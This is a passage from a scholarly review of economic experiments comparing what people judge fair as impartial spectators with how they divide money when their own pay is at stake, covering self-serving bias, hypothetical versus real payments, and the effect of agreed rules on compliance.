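- Replacing each possible result of a lottery with one the chooser likes at least as much, without changing the probabilities, never makes the lottery worse in the chooser's eyes.

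The first assumption excludes extreme spite. A spiteful person might care only about how far ahead of someone else they are. When they gamble alone they can never fall behind, so their choices give no evidence of how they would treat a gamble that might leave them behind. The second assumption excludes people so altruistic that no amount of money for themselves could make up for what others lose.

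If the assumptions hold, someone who is selfish when dividing sure amounts will choose behind the veil exactly as they would choose gambles for themselves. Harsanyi and Rawls held that reason constrains choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk and to other people are matters of taste. Kariv and Zame conclude that if those tastes determine veiled choices, it is hard to see why the choices should have special moral authority. A follower of Rawls can reply that the result does not apply to the original position, where people do not know their own attitudes to risk.

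Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026) extended and tested the theory in *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*. Participants made risky choices for themselves, divided sure amounts between themselves and others, and made risky choices that also affected others. After allowing for errors within each kind of choice, the researchers found that a large majority chose consistently with the predicted link.

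The assumption about lotteries nevertheless conflicts with a common view of fairness. Suppose you can keep a prize of 40 dollars, give it to somebody else or toss a coin for it, and you would rather keep it than give it away. The coin toss gives you the result you like less half the time, so under the assumption you cannot prefer it to keeping the prize. Yet people often do prefer the toss, because it gives both people a chance at the prize. When Feldman and López Vargas let participants choose the probabilities, 50% to 60% consistently gave up some of their own chance of the better result. Fudenberg and Levine (2010) show in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* that standard expected utility theory cannot represent this concern for equal chances.

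Someone who cares about equal chances may accept an unequal division behind the veil because everyone has the same chance of the best position, but they might object to the same division if somebody had assigned the positions. Their choice behind the veil would then understate how much they dislike inequality that does not come from a fair draw.

### Spectators who dislike risk for others

In the German experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, veiled choosers equalised final amounts less often than spectators, who had no position of their own, even though equalising wasted no money. If veiled choosers wanted equality for the same reasons as spectators and also wanted insurance, they would be expected to propose more equality than spectators do. The researchers attribute the result to some veiled choosers enjoying the gamble. Veiled choosers who rated themselves more willing to take risks, on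 a scale from 0 to 10, proposed less equality.

Aguiar and colleagues report that risk attitudes affected only the veiled choosers, but their figures do not establish this. In their model of who departed from equality, the estimated effect of risk tolerance was 0.17 for veiled choosers, 0.14 for spectators who had drawn a position of their own and 0.11 for detached spectators. The spectator estimates were not statistically significant, but each spectator group had only 42 people, compared with 156 veiled choosers. The effect may have been just as large among the spectators, who had nothing to insure.

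*When merit breeds luck (or not)* (Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian, 2023) reports a similar result from Venice. Its 180 participants played twelve rounds in changing groups of three. In each round, one person was a spectator with a fixed 75 points, while the other two took a short quiz. The better performer earned 100 points and the worse performer 50, and then luck moved 20 or 40 points from one to the other. All three voted on a tax that would narrow the gap between the two incomes without reducing their total, and the middle vote took effect.

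In half of the sessions, the two quiz-takers knew who had done better before they voted. They voted mainly in their own interest when they knew, and less selfishly when they didn't, even after Bernasconi and colleagues accounted for their risk attitudes and their guesses about who had won. The remaining difference may reflect fairness, but the guesses were unpaid answers on a five-point scale, a rough measure of their confidence.

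The spectators had the same information and the same pay in all sessions. The table shows their average tax votes.

| Better and worse performer's incomes after luck | Quiz-takers knew who had done better | Quiz-takers did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 70 | 55% | 48% |
| 120 and 30 | 64% | 60% |
| 140 and 10 | 69% | 75% |
| 60 and 90 | 61% | 72% |

Only the last row, in which luck put the worse performer ahead, shows a statistically significant difference (p = 0.033). Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that spectators may be reluctant to take income from people who already know it is theirs. If so, this is another way impartial judgments can depend on more than the division itself. But this was one of four comparisons, and in two of the others spectators voted for slightly lower taxes when the quiz-takers did not know, so the result needs to be replicated.

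When the quiz-takers did not know their positions, spectators who were more willing to take risks voted for lower taxes, by about three percentage points for each step on a ten-point scale of risk tolerance. There was no such relation when the quiz-takers knew their positions. The spectators' own pay was safe in both cases, so they may have been insuring the quiz-takers, using their own dislike of risk as a guide. A link between risk attitudes and redistribution therefore does not prove that people want to protect themselves.

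Participants also changed roles from round to round, which may have made the spectators less impartial. In the sessions where quiz-takers knew their positions, spectators who had more often been the better performer in earlier rounds voted for higher taxes when luck had put the worse performer ahead. A higher tax in that case benefits the better performer.

### One extra option

Even a detached spectator's choice can depend heavily on how the researcher asks the question. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, recruited Americans through an online labour market. Each worker had completed ten minutes of work and chosen a lottery ticket, worth either 400 points or nothing, over a certain 140 points. In each pair of workers, one won and the other lost. Spectators then decided how much of the winner's money to transfer to the loser, knowing that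 their decision might count.

One group of 106 spectators typed a number from 0 to 400. Another 100 first chose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and saw the same number box only if they chose the first. Both groups could bring about the same divisions.

| Spectators' decision | Number only | With the extra option |
|---|---|---|
| Left the incomes alone | 12.3% | 38.0% |
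| Split the money equally | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Gave everything to the loser | 12% | 1% |
| Average Gini coefficient after the decision | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Inequality increased by 0.14 on the Gini scale, more than two-thirds of the difference that Almås and colleagues found between American and Norwegian spectators. An earlier version of the experiment with a slightly different procedure had a similar effect, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

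It is harder to say which version better reflects what the spectators thought was fair. Telle and Tjøtta suggest that the extra option may have given people who didn't mind inequality a respectable way to leave it in place. In that case, the first version exaggerated their support for equality. The option may also have made spectators consider whether they had any right to interfere with a gamble that both workers had chosen, or they may have taken it as a sign that the researchers expected some of them to refuse. Refusing also meant one fewer decision, so some may have done it to save time.

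Some spectators in the first group may also have misunderstood the box or typed a number carelessly. Few views of fairness would justify simply swapping the winner and the loser, and transfers that gave everything to the loser nearly disappeared with the extra question, which may have prompted closer reading. If so, the first version mismeasured some people's views.

A study that compares impartial judgments with later votes should therefore use the same wording and options for both, as the Brown experiment did. In the Kraków experiment, students could vote for a 0% tax to keep existing incomes unchanged, but the 105-złoty question didn't involve any existing incomes. This difference may have contributed to the gap between what students called fair and how they voted.

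## How self-interest displaces a fairness norm

A Kraków student who endorsed piecework pay, turned out to be a low earner and then voted for a high tax broke their own rule, but the vote doesn't show whether they still believed in it. Three possible explanations predict different things. The student may still have believed in the rule but wanted the money more. The student may have decided, on turning out to be the poorer of the two, that four sheets weren't worth 60 PLN after all. Or the student may never have believed in the rule strongly, because their own money wasn't at stake when they answered a question about three strangers.

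| What happened | What a researcher should then observe |
|---|---|
| The student kept the norm but wanted the money more | The student still recommends 15–30–60 for strangers, and takes less when taking does more harm |
| The student changed the norm | The student now recommends a different division for strangers, one that favours people in the student's own position |
| The norm was cheap to state | The recommendation for strangers changes once the strangers receive real money, even though the student still has nothing at stake |

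Czarnik asked the students only once what was fair, so his data cannot settle which of these happened. Other experiments come closer.

### Wanting the money more

To analyse their 2007 experiment, in which pairs of Norwegian business students divided the proceeds of their investments, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, describe a person who has a view of fairness and keeps it, but who also wants money. This person divides a total of *X* kroner with somebody else and believes that *m* kroner is their own fair share. If they take *y*, their utility is

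V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

where γ measures how much they value money and β how much they dislike departing from the fair share. Each extra krone adds γ. It also adds about β(y − m)/X to the penalty, which is zero at the fair share and grows as the person moves further above it. The person keeps taking until the gain and the penalty from one more krone are equal, which happens at

y = m + (γ/β)X

Anyone who values money at all therefore takes more than they consider fair, because they feel little guilt about taking the first krone above their fair share. The excess is a fixed fraction of the total, γ/β, whatever they consider fair. The estimates imply a fraction of about 0.13 for the median student.

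Suppose one student invested 200 kroner at the high rate of return, which quadrupled the money, and another invested 100 at the low rate, which doubled it. The first produced 800 kroner and the second 200, for a total of 1,000. The table shows what each would take if both had the median student's fraction.

| View of fairness | Fair share of the student who produced 800 | What that student takes | Fair share of the student who produced 200 | What that student takes |
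|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 500 | 630 | 500 | 630 |
| Correct only for luck | 667 | 797 | 333 | 463 |
| Pay by the value of output | 800 | 930 | 200 | 330 |

Everyone takes 130 kroner more than their own fairness rule allows, but each extra krone the rule allows still raises the amount they take by one krone. A student who produced 200 kroner and believes in paying by output therefore takes 300 kroner less than one who believes in equal shares.

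This relation no longer holds when people reach the limit of what they can take, because a modest change in what they consider fair then doesn't alter what they do. A student who believes in equality takes all 1,000 kroner if γ/β is 0.5 or more. The student who produced 800 and believes in paying by output takes everything once γ/β reaches 0.2, so taking it all doesn't prove that a person is indifferent to fairness. These limits may partly explain why spectator choices at Brown predicted so little about individual stakeholders, who mostly chose one limit or the other.

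In the experiment, 96 students each had 300 kroner (about 50 dollars) to invest and proposed how to divide the total with each of two partners. On average, they offered the other person 27%. The average fair offer is 50% under any view of fairness, because the two people's fair shares always add up to the whole. Almost a third of the offers left the other person with nothing, and 27% were equal splits.

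Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three views required. Sorting individuals by their offers was therefore pointless, so Cappelen and colleagues estimated how common each view was from how offers changed with the investments and the rates of return. They estimated that 43.5% of the students were egalitarians, 38.1% wanted to correct only for luck and 18.4% were libertarians. Leaving out any of the three views made the model fit the offers clearly worse. Because there were so few students, the egalitarian share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 61%.

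The students also differed greatly in how much weight they gave to fairness. An estimated 35% or so gave it so little that they would usually take everything, another 35% mostly followed their own view of what was fair, and the remaining 30% compromised between the two. Students with the same view of fairness could therefore behave quite differently, which makes it harder to predict a person's choice from their impartial judgment alone.

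These results depend on the model, because nobody asked the students what they considered fair. In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) established the norm separately by using spectators, who had no stake in the money. In his experiment at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, students stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes for five minutes at 50 cents a letter. The spectators followed something close to the piecework norm. Other students played what economists call a dictator game, dividing the money between themselves and a partner who had no say.

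These 24 "dictators" had done 52% of the letters on average and took 64% of the money. Those who had done more took more, by about 68 cents for each additional dollar they were due under the norm. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is roughly 20 cents to more than a dollar), but it fits the idea that people who take more than their fair share can still be responding to a norm.

### Changing one's mind about what is fair

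People may also come to believe that the larger share is fair. Self-serving bias is the tendency to adopt whichever fairness principle or factual belief favours oneself. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that each student held one view of fairness throughout, then checked whether students had switched views. If both students in a pair had invested the same amount at the same rate, all three views call for an equal split, so switching cannot justify taking more. In the other situations, a student who always picked the most favourable view could justify taking 59% on average instead of 50%.

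The students took 71% when the views agreed and 73% when they did not. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that switching was probably not widespread, but the test could easily have missed a good deal of it. Only 44 of the 190 proposals came from situations where the views agreed, and sampling error could move the difference by about seven points either way. About 30% of the students also took everything in both kinds of situation, so they could not have taken more.

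Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2011), in *Self-interest and fairness*, used a similar dictator game, in which the two people received different rates of pay for their effort, and reached the opposite conclusion. The principle that best explained the dictators' choices depended on whether they had the higher or the lower rate. They seemed to choose whichever principle left them with more money.

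An invented example shows why it is tempting to choose the fairness principle that favors oneself. Greta answers 12 questions at 1 euro each and Hugo answers 8 at 2 euros each, so they have 28 euros to divide. Greta can argue that pay should be proportional to the number of answers, which gives her 16.80 euros. Hugo can argue that people should keep what they have earned, which gives him 16 euros. An outsider might endorse either principle, but their claims add up to 4.80 euros more than there is to divide.

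It is hard to prove from such choices alone that anyone's beliefs have changed. A convinced egalitarian who gives in to temptation and takes 667 of the 1,000 kroner in the Norwegian example makes the same choice as someone who sincerely wants to correct only for luck. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the same people think is fair for others.

#### Judging for strangers afterwards

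In another version of the letter experiment, Konow had both members of each pair prepare ten letters, but one received a higher rate than the other. Each pair always earned 10 dollars in total. The instructions stated that the difference in rates was "completely arbitrary". Of the 24 spectators, 21 split the money exactly equally.

The 36 dictators in this version always had the higher rate, and they took 59% on average. Immediately afterwards, without warning, they were paid a fixed 3 dollars to divide the earnings of two strangers with the same pair of rates. Dictators who had persuaded themselves that the higher rate justified a larger share should have given the stranger with that rate more than half, while those who had known all along that they were taking too much had no reason to favour that stranger.

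On average, they gave the better-paid stranger 56%. Konow's model fits the choices of 31 of the 36, who behaved as follows.

| What they took for themselves | What they gave the better-paid stranger | Number of dictators |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 14 |
| More than half | Half | 5 |
| More than half | The same share as they had taken | 9 |
| More than half | More than half, but less than they had taken | 3 |

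Konow explains this by adding to the trade-off the effort of changing a belief about what is fair. People feel uncomfortable when they take more than they believe is fair, and they can reduce the discomfort by taking less or by changing the belief. To change it, they have to find an argument and accept it. One dictator who had taken the larger share wrote, "I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

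By this measure, 12 of the 17 dictators who took more than half had deceived themselves to some extent. Konow calculates that the changed belief accounts for, on average, 57% of each person's excess. Measured in money, the proportion is smaller, about 40%. The dictators who took more than half took 73% on average and gave the better-paid stranger 59%, so the changed belief accounts for 9 of the 23 percentage points they took above an equal share.

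The wish to appear consistent could produce the same pattern. The dictators had just written down their reasons for the first division, and the experimenter knew who they were. Nine of the 12 supposed self-deceivers repeated their earlier division, as they might have done if they knew it was greedy but didn't want to admit it. Konow argues that his measure more likely understates self-deception, partly because people could return to an honest view once they had nothing to gain. Almost a quarter of the dictators who took too much said they doubted that their partner existed, which may have been a sincere doubt or a convenient excuse.

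A 1995 experiment by Babcock and co-authors, which Konow summarises, varied when people learned their role in a dispute. Participants read the details of a real injury lawsuit and then negotiated a settlement as plaintiff or defendant, with their own pay depending on it. Some knew their role before they read the case. Others learned it only after reading and writing down what they considered fair. Those who learned it later were more likely to agree on what was fair, and they settled more often and more quickly. Since the groups otherwise did the same things, knowing their role beforehand must have influenced how people judged the evidence.

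If the low earners in Kraków also changed their minds once they knew their position, Czarnik's test compared their votes with a view they no longer held.

#### Taking credit for success

A person can also keep a fairness principle but change their belief about the facts. Someone who thinks that effort deserves reward and luck does not can oppose a tax on their own income by deciding that they earned it through effort. *Political Self-Serving Bias and Redistribution* (Deffains, Espinosa and Thöni, 2015) tested this with 96 participants in Strasbourg, who each counted zeros and ones in rows of digits. Half did an easy version and half a hard one, without knowing which. Participants learned only whether they had done better or worse than the median.

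Deffains and colleagues asked participants about six possible influences on their results, such as the difficulty of the task and their own motivation, and the two groups' answers differed significantly for four of them. The researchers then picked two participants in each session, and everyone else decided how many tokens to move from the richer of the two to the poorer, which could not change the deciders' own pay. Deciders who had done worse than the median moved 43.8% of the available tokens, compared with 30.4% for those who had done better (p = 0.013).

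Chance largely determined which participants succeeded. In two of the four sessions, everyone with the easy task finished above the median, and in the others only 16% of those with the hard task did. The successful participants were therefore probably no less egalitarian to begin with. Their success seems to have changed what they considered fair for other people, even though they had nothing to gain.

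It is less certain that this happened because their view of effort and luck changed. They may instead have sympathised with the person whose position resembled their own. Some spectators did so in the German experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, which involved no task to take credit for.

The participants then chose rules for sharing the earnings from future tasks, which would be quite different from the first. Those who had succeeded gave more weight to a rule that rewarded effort and less to equal sharing. Deffains and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias carries over between tasks. The evidence is weaker here because the new rules would affect the participants' own pay, and people who had just done well may have expected to do well again.

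#### Contributors and non-contributors

Dezső and Koch (2024), in *Self-serving redistributive preferences among natives and immigrants in the UK*, had the same people judge how to divide money from both sides. The 688 participants, half born in the UK and half abroad, labelled pictures online. Everyone did the same work for the same pay, and some of the labelling was unpaid. A random draw then preserved the unpaid work of one member of each pair, the "contributor", and the instructions described the money to be divided as the product of that work. Each participant was the contributor in two rounds and the non-contributor in two.

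Participants could choose among eleven divisions of £1.60, keeping between 60 pence and £1 for themselves, in steps of 4 pence. They also guessed what 40 UK residents with no stake would consider fair, with closer guesses giving them a better chance of a 20-pence bonus. The same people expected these spectators to favour an equal split when they themselves were non-contributors, but to favour giving them more than half when they were contributors. Dezső and Koch conclude that people favoured equity, or reward in proportion to contributions, when it helped them, and equality when it did not.

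The effect was small, however, and the difference between the roles' guesses is not in itself evidence of bias. The spectators gave contributors about an eighth of a step more than half, and non-contributors that much less, so perfect guesses would have differed by a quarter of a step between the two roles. The participants' guesses differed by about that much. People in both roles showed a self-serving bias by expecting about half a penny too much. Some errors even went against people's own interests, as when participants born abroad wrongly expected the spectators to favour natives over them.

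Participants took amounts much further from an equal split than the amounts they expected the spectators to call fair. When taking an extra penny cost the partner only a penny, participants took about 4 pence more than half on average, but they guessed that the spectators would call only about half a penny more than half fair. They must have known that the spectators would consider most of this excess unfair, though some may have privately disagreed.

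In another version, each penny people took above an equal split cost their partner two. They took about 40% less, while their guesses about fairness hardly changed, as one would expect if people weigh a fairly stable view of what is fair against money. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a trade-off than for a change of norm, despite the paper's title. However, only a few pence were at stake, so participants had little reason to deceive themselves.

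### Answers that cost nothing

The answers to the 105-złoty question may have been more high-minded than the tax votes because the question involved no real money, or because the students had no stake in the division.

| | Hypothetical money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money between other people | The 105-złoty question in Kraków | Spectators' taxes at Brown |
| Dividing money between oneself and others | An imagined dictator game | Tax votes in Kraków, stakeholders' taxes at Brown |

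*Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) compared an unpaid survey with spectator decisions that differed only in that they might determine a real person's earnings, which ranged from 500 to 5,700 dollars a month. Most earlier spectator experiments had involved only a few dollars. The two methods gave nearly identical results, and the views the survey measured were stable over time. Most respondents took positions between strict egalitarianism and libertarianism.

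If the same is true of the Kraków students, paying A, B and C real money would have made little difference to their answers. But a spectator gives up nothing whether the money is real or hypothetical, so similar answers show only that people take the hypothetical question seriously, not that they would give up their own money for the principle. A person can answer honestly and carefully but hold the view too weakly to act on it when doing so would cost them money.

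When people divide money between themselves and someone else, paying them gives them a personal stake in the decision. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 UK residents to divide £1 with a stranger online. Everyone in one group would be paid, those in a second group had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and those in a third divided hypothetical money. All three groups gave away about 42% on average. The researchers then ran the game with £5 and 308 new participants.

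| Payment for dividing £5 | Average amount given | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | £1.57 | 31.4% |
| One-in-ten chance | £2.12 | 42.4% |
| Hypothetical | £2.05 | 41.1% |

People were about 50 pence more selfish when the £5 was real and certain. A 10% chance of dividing £5 is worth only 50 pence, perhaps too little to matter to them. But uncertain payment doesn't always hide self-interest. Stakeholders at Brown, where the sums were much larger, chose very selfishly even though each decision was unlikely to take effect.

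Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that, at both amounts, hypothetical answers clustered more closely around an equal split than decisions about real money did. Economists often expect hypothetical answers to be careless and therefore more scattered. With £1, the hypothetical answers were closer together mostly because fewer people gave everything away, rather than because fewer kept everything. A hypothetical question may therefore make a group look more united behind equality than it is when money is at stake, even if the average stays the same.

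The researchers also found that many people don't understand what "hypothetical" means. They gave each of 299 more participants one of three descriptions of an unpaid game and asked how likely somebody was to receive real money.

| Wording of the instructions | Average estimated chance of real payment | Participants certain that nobody would be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Asked them to imagine the situation | 40% | About 10% |
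| Called the payments hypothetical | 30% | Under 30% |
| Said the money was not real | 10% | About 70% |

Almost everyone passed a check at the end, so simple inattention does not explain this. Those who read that the money was not real gave £2.03 on average, compared with £1.64 among those who read that it was hypothetical (p = 0.01). The £1.64 average is much lower than the £2.05 that participants had given two weeks earlier in the hypothetical £5 game, and close to what people gave when the money was real. Asking about the chance of payment just before the decision may have made people think harder about the money. The gap between hypothetical and real generosity seems to depend on details of wording that researchers rarely check.

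Such misunderstandings should matter less for a question like Czarnik's, because people who mistakenly think that A, B and C will be paid still gain nothing from their answer. Hypothetical money also cannot explain the gap between the taxes that high and low earners chose at Brown, because every choice there involved real dollars.

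## When people keep to what they judged fair

The Kraków students who endorsed piecework pay had not promised anyone that they would follow that rule, and most of the low earners Czarnik could test went on to break it. In other experiments, people agreed on a rule with the person it would affect, or were shown their earlier opinion again when they made their decision. Both steps usually brought behaviour closer to the impartial judgment, though a considerable gap remained.

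### Agreeing on a rule with a partner

In *Liberal egalitarian justice in the distribution of a common output*, Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues (2022) had 236 students at the University of Granada work in pairs. The students used a table to convert words into numbers, and each correct word added 15 cents to the pair's common pot. A random draw gave one member of each pair six minutes for the task and the other ten. Both then saw how much each had produced and proposed a division of the pot, and a second random draw decided whose proposal took effect. They could claim any percentage up to 100% or pick one of five named rules.

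Suppose the member with six minutes codes four words a minute and the member with ten minutes codes six words a minute. They produce 24 and 60 words, worth €12.60 in total.

| Rule | Member with six minutes | Member with ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | €6.30 | €6.30 |
| Each keeps their own output | €3.60 | €9.00 |
| Each keeps the output of their first six minutes, and they share the rest equally | €5.40 | €7.20 |
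| Pay in proportion to speed | €5.04 | €7.56 |
| The decider takes everything | €12.60 or nothing | €12.60 or nothing |

Under the piecework norm, members keep their own output. Degli Antoni and colleagues were most interested in the rule about the first six minutes, which they call a redress rule. Under this rule, members keep what they produced in those six minutes but share the output of the four extra minutes, because nobody did anything to deserve the extra time. The luckier member isn't fully paid for working longer, but the researchers considered this negligible because the task was so easy.

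Eighty students worked and then divided the pot without first agreeing on a rule. The other pairs had to agree on one of the five rules before anyone knew who would get ten minutes. Everyone knew the agreement was not binding, but a pair that failed to reach one would have gone home with only the €3 attendance fee. Forty pairs bargained without words, proposing rules on their screens until their proposals matched. Another 38 pairs had five minutes to discuss the rules in an anonymous written chat. The researchers banned threats and promises of side payments. In one chat, a student argued for the redress rule because it would keep the final difference small and make pay depend more on what each person did. The partner, who had suggested paying by speed, agreed.

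The redress rule was chosen by 23 of the 40 bargaining pairs and 22 of the 38 chat pairs. Only eight pairs in all chose the piecework norm, which 58% of the Kraków students had endorsed. The 105-złoty question did not mention luck, while the Granada students knew that a random draw was about to give one of them more time.

When the students divided the pot, the screen highlighted the rule they had agreed on, but they could ignore it. The table shows what they chose. The figures for students without an agreement come from an earlier version of the paper, *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract* (2016).

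| Final division | No agreement | After bargaining | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redress rule | 16% | 40% | 41% |
| Equal split | 23% | 18% | 21% |
| Own output | 23% | 23% | 7% |
| In proportion to speed | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Everything for oneself | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Some other percentage | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| *Kept to the agreed rule* | – | *49%* | *71%* |

Of the 156 students with an agreement, 93 kept to it. The difference between chat and bargaining is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but it appeared only among men. Among students who had agreed on the redress rule, the difference was smaller (68% kept to it after a chat and 54% after bargaining) and could easily be due to chance. The three groups of students differed in gender, age and income. When Degli Antoni and colleagues allowed the effect of an agreement to vary with these characteristics, they could no longer be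 confident that bargaining had made the redress rule more common.

Most of the 35 students who abandoned the redress rule switched to another fairness rule. Thirteen kept their own output, nine chose an equal split and five chose pay by speed, while only four took everything. Most students with no agreement also chose a recognisable fairness rule. An agreement may therefore have worked partly by making it harder for people to pick whichever principle suited them once they knew their position, the kind of self-serving bias that Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido described. It probably also restrained some greed, since 11 of the 80 students without an agreement claimed everything, compared with nine of the 156 who had one.

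Keeping to the redress rule demands more of the member with ten minutes. In the example above, that member gives up €1.80 compared with keeping their own output, and €5.40 compared with taking everything. Degli Antoni and colleagues found no significant difference between the two members' compliance, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

### Expecting the other person to comply

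The researchers connect these results to what Rawls called a sense of justice, people's readiness to follow agreed principles, even at some sacrifice, as long as they expect others to do the same. After dividing the pot, the students could earn a euro for correctly guessing what their partner had chosen and expected of them. After a chat, 79% thought their partner would keep to the agreement, compared with 63% after bargaining.

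Most participants expected their partner to keep the agreement, whether or not they kept it themselves. The published percentages imply that 72 of the 93 who kept it expected this, as did 38 of the 63 who broke it. Most of those who broke it therefore weren't protecting themselves from a partner they distrusted. Breaking it couldn't have protected them anyway, because only one member's decision took effect.

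People's beliefs about what their partner expected of them mattered more. Of the 93 people who kept the agreement, 84 believed their partner was counting on them to do so, compared with 31 of the 63 who broke it. When the researchers put both beliefs in the same statistical model, only the belief about the partner's expectations was clearly related to compliance. Perhaps people keep agreements partly because they don't want to let somebody down. But the students reported their beliefs after deciding, and someone who had just broken an agreement may have preferred to think their partner hadn't expected them to keep it.

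Once the model included these beliefs, the overall difference between chat and bargaining was no longer significant, which suggests that talking worked by convincing each person that the other was relying on them. The veil's contribution is less clear. Degli Antoni and colleagues did not test agreements between people who already knew their positions, because they thought bargaining power and sympathy would make the results too hard to interpret. Bjerk's high earners became more willing to share after exchanging messages, even though they already knew their earnings, so discussion can change decisions without a veil.

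### A private answer to the wrong question

Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, had tested a veil of ignorance without an agreement in the same laboratory a year earlier. The students did the same task with the same unequal time limits, but they were offered no named rules and each claimed a percentage of the pot. Half of them first spent two minutes behind the veil considering how to divide the pot, and privately entered the percentage they should claim, knowing they could change it later.

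| Average claim | Students with six minutes | Students with ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim, no earlier question | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Answer behind the veil | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| Final claim after answering | 74.0% | 85.8% |

Luckier students who had answered the question claimed eight points more than luckier students who had not (p = 0.03). Marcon and colleagues had expected the question to work as a moral reminder and make the luckier students share more. With 40 students in each group, the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the predicted restraint. The researchers conclude that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance does little by itself, while a real agreement gives people a new reason to act.

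The answers behind the veil suggest a simpler explanation, that these students treated the question as an invitation to plan their claim and so had no impartial judgment to keep to or abandon. On average, they wrote that they should get about 76% of the pot. Two people cannot both have 76%, so no rule that treats the members alike could produce such answers. As plans, the answers predicted behaviour well. Among students with six minutes, each extra percentage point in the answer went with about 0.9 points more in the final claim, compared with 0.6 among students with ten minutes.

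The missing list of rules may matter too. In the later Granada experiment, 61% of the students without an agreement chose the equal split, the redress rule or their own output. They saw what each principle would pay, which may have made them think about fairness in a way that typing a percentage into an empty box did not. This is plausible because the decisions of Telle and Tjøtta's spectators changed a great deal when they saw one extra option, but nobody has tested it with the Granada task.

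### Seeing one's own opinion again

An unpaid, private opinion can affect behaviour if the question is really about what is right. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, gave 320 deciders at the University of Bonn 36 choices between two options, each setting a payment for the decider and one for a passive partner. One option always paid the decider 10 tokens (10 cents) more. Giving up those tokens raised the partner's payment in half of the choices and lowered it in the other half.

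People with different ideas of fairness could therefore make opposite sacrifices. A decider with 110 tokens could give up 10 to raise the partner's amount from 120 to 204, which increases both the total and the inequality. A decider with 90 tokens could give up 10 to cut the partner's amount from 180 to 96, which reduces the total but makes the two nearly equal.

Some participants said which option they found morally right in each of the 36 choices before they knew whether they would be the decider or the partner. They were not paid for their answers, and nobody else saw them. Those who became deciders then made the choices for money, with their own opinions displayed on the screen. Other participants made the paid choices without first stating an opinion.

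Kurschilgen measured generosity by adding up the tokens that deciders gave up across all the choices. A person who always increased the total would score 180. Deciders who had not stated an opinion gave up 37 tokens on average, and those who had gave up 71 (p = 0.005). Among deciders who saw how earlier participants had chosen, the averages were 32 without a stated opinion and 60 with one.

Even so, people gave up fewer tokens than they had said was right, about 65 rather than about 102 when both versions are combined. Those who had not stated an opinion gave up about 35. If their opinions would have been similar, stating and seeing an opinion closed a little under half of the gap between what people considered right and what they would otherwise have done.

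#### Less selfish and further apart

Kurschilgen had predicted that moral reflection would also drive people's choices apart. In his model, each person's choice is a weighted average of the most profitable action, what other people do and what the person considers right. If two people face the same profits and the same behaviour by others, and each gives their own moral ideal a weight *w*, the distance between their choices is

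*w* × |*x* − *y*|

where *x* and *y* are their ideals. More weight on morality makes both less selfish and moves them further from each other.

Suppose Ida and Jonas are each poorer than their partners. Ida thinks it right to give up 80 tokens to raise her partner's income, while Jonas thinks it right to give up 80 to lower his partner's. If each gives morality a weight of a quarter and neither cares what others do, Ida gives up 20 tokens to raise her partner's income and Jonas gives up 20 to lower his partner's, so their choices are 40 tokens apart. With a weight of a half, each gives up 40 and their choices are 80 apart.

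The data fit the prediction. Kurschilgen measured polarisation as the standard deviation of choices along this dimension. It rose from 33 to 44 tokens among deciders who stated an opinion (p = 0.002), and from 28 to 37 among those who also saw what others had done (p = 0.027). Opinions were more spread out than the choices that followed, with a standard deviation of 52 for opinions and 40 for choices when both versions are combined.

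"Polarisation" here means a wider spread, and the participants did not divide into two equal camps. When asked their opinion, 47% of the deciders favoured a larger total, 18% greater equality and 18% the interests of the poorer person, while 14% thought it right to take the more profitable option every time. Much of the wider spread was between men and women. After stating an opinion, men moved towards larger totals and women towards equality.

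Comparing the opinions with the choices also helps show whether people change their norm when money is at stake or just follow it less, which Czarnik's data could not show. Deciders who had favoured larger totals gave up fewer tokens than they had called right, but they did not start favouring equality. Egalitarians also became more selfish but still leaned towards equality. Both groups seem to have wanted the money more, rather than adopted a more convenient principle.

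Keeping to their stated opinion cost deciders very little, however. Only one choice in each set of nine counted for payment, so the 65 tokens cost them about 7 cents on average, compared with about 4 cents for deciders who had stated no opinion. Kurschilgen also left out the 54 deciders whose choices were inconsistent with one another. Everyone who stated an opinion also saw it again, so it is unclear whether stating it would have been enough on its own.

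Seeing what others had chosen made no significant difference, even though most people had taken the more profitable option in each of the 36 choices. In Granada, by contrast, beliefs about a partner were closely related to compliance. The behaviour of strangers may matter less than the expectations of someone with whom one has an agreement.

#### Deciding for others first

In *On the Malleability of Fairness Ideals* (Dengler-Roscher, Montinari and colleagues, 2018), participants earned money through work, then divided earnings both between two other people and between themselves and another person. The researchers varied which decision came first. Participants tended to take more than they had earned when the money included their own. This tendency was weaker among those who had decided for others first, but only if they had never taken part in a similar experiment.

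Everyone in the Brown experiment chose as a spectator first. If that order made some newcomers' later choices less selfish there too, the true gap between spectators and stakeholders is wider than Durante and colleagues measured.

Experience may also matter for the Granada students, who had taken part in about two earlier experiments on average. Among those whom Marcon and colleagues did not question beforehand, each earlier experiment was associated with a claim about 3.6 percentage points higher. Students who know these games may have learned to treat them as a way to earn money, or those who enjoy earning money in them may be more likely to come back.

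### Living under a rule the group chose

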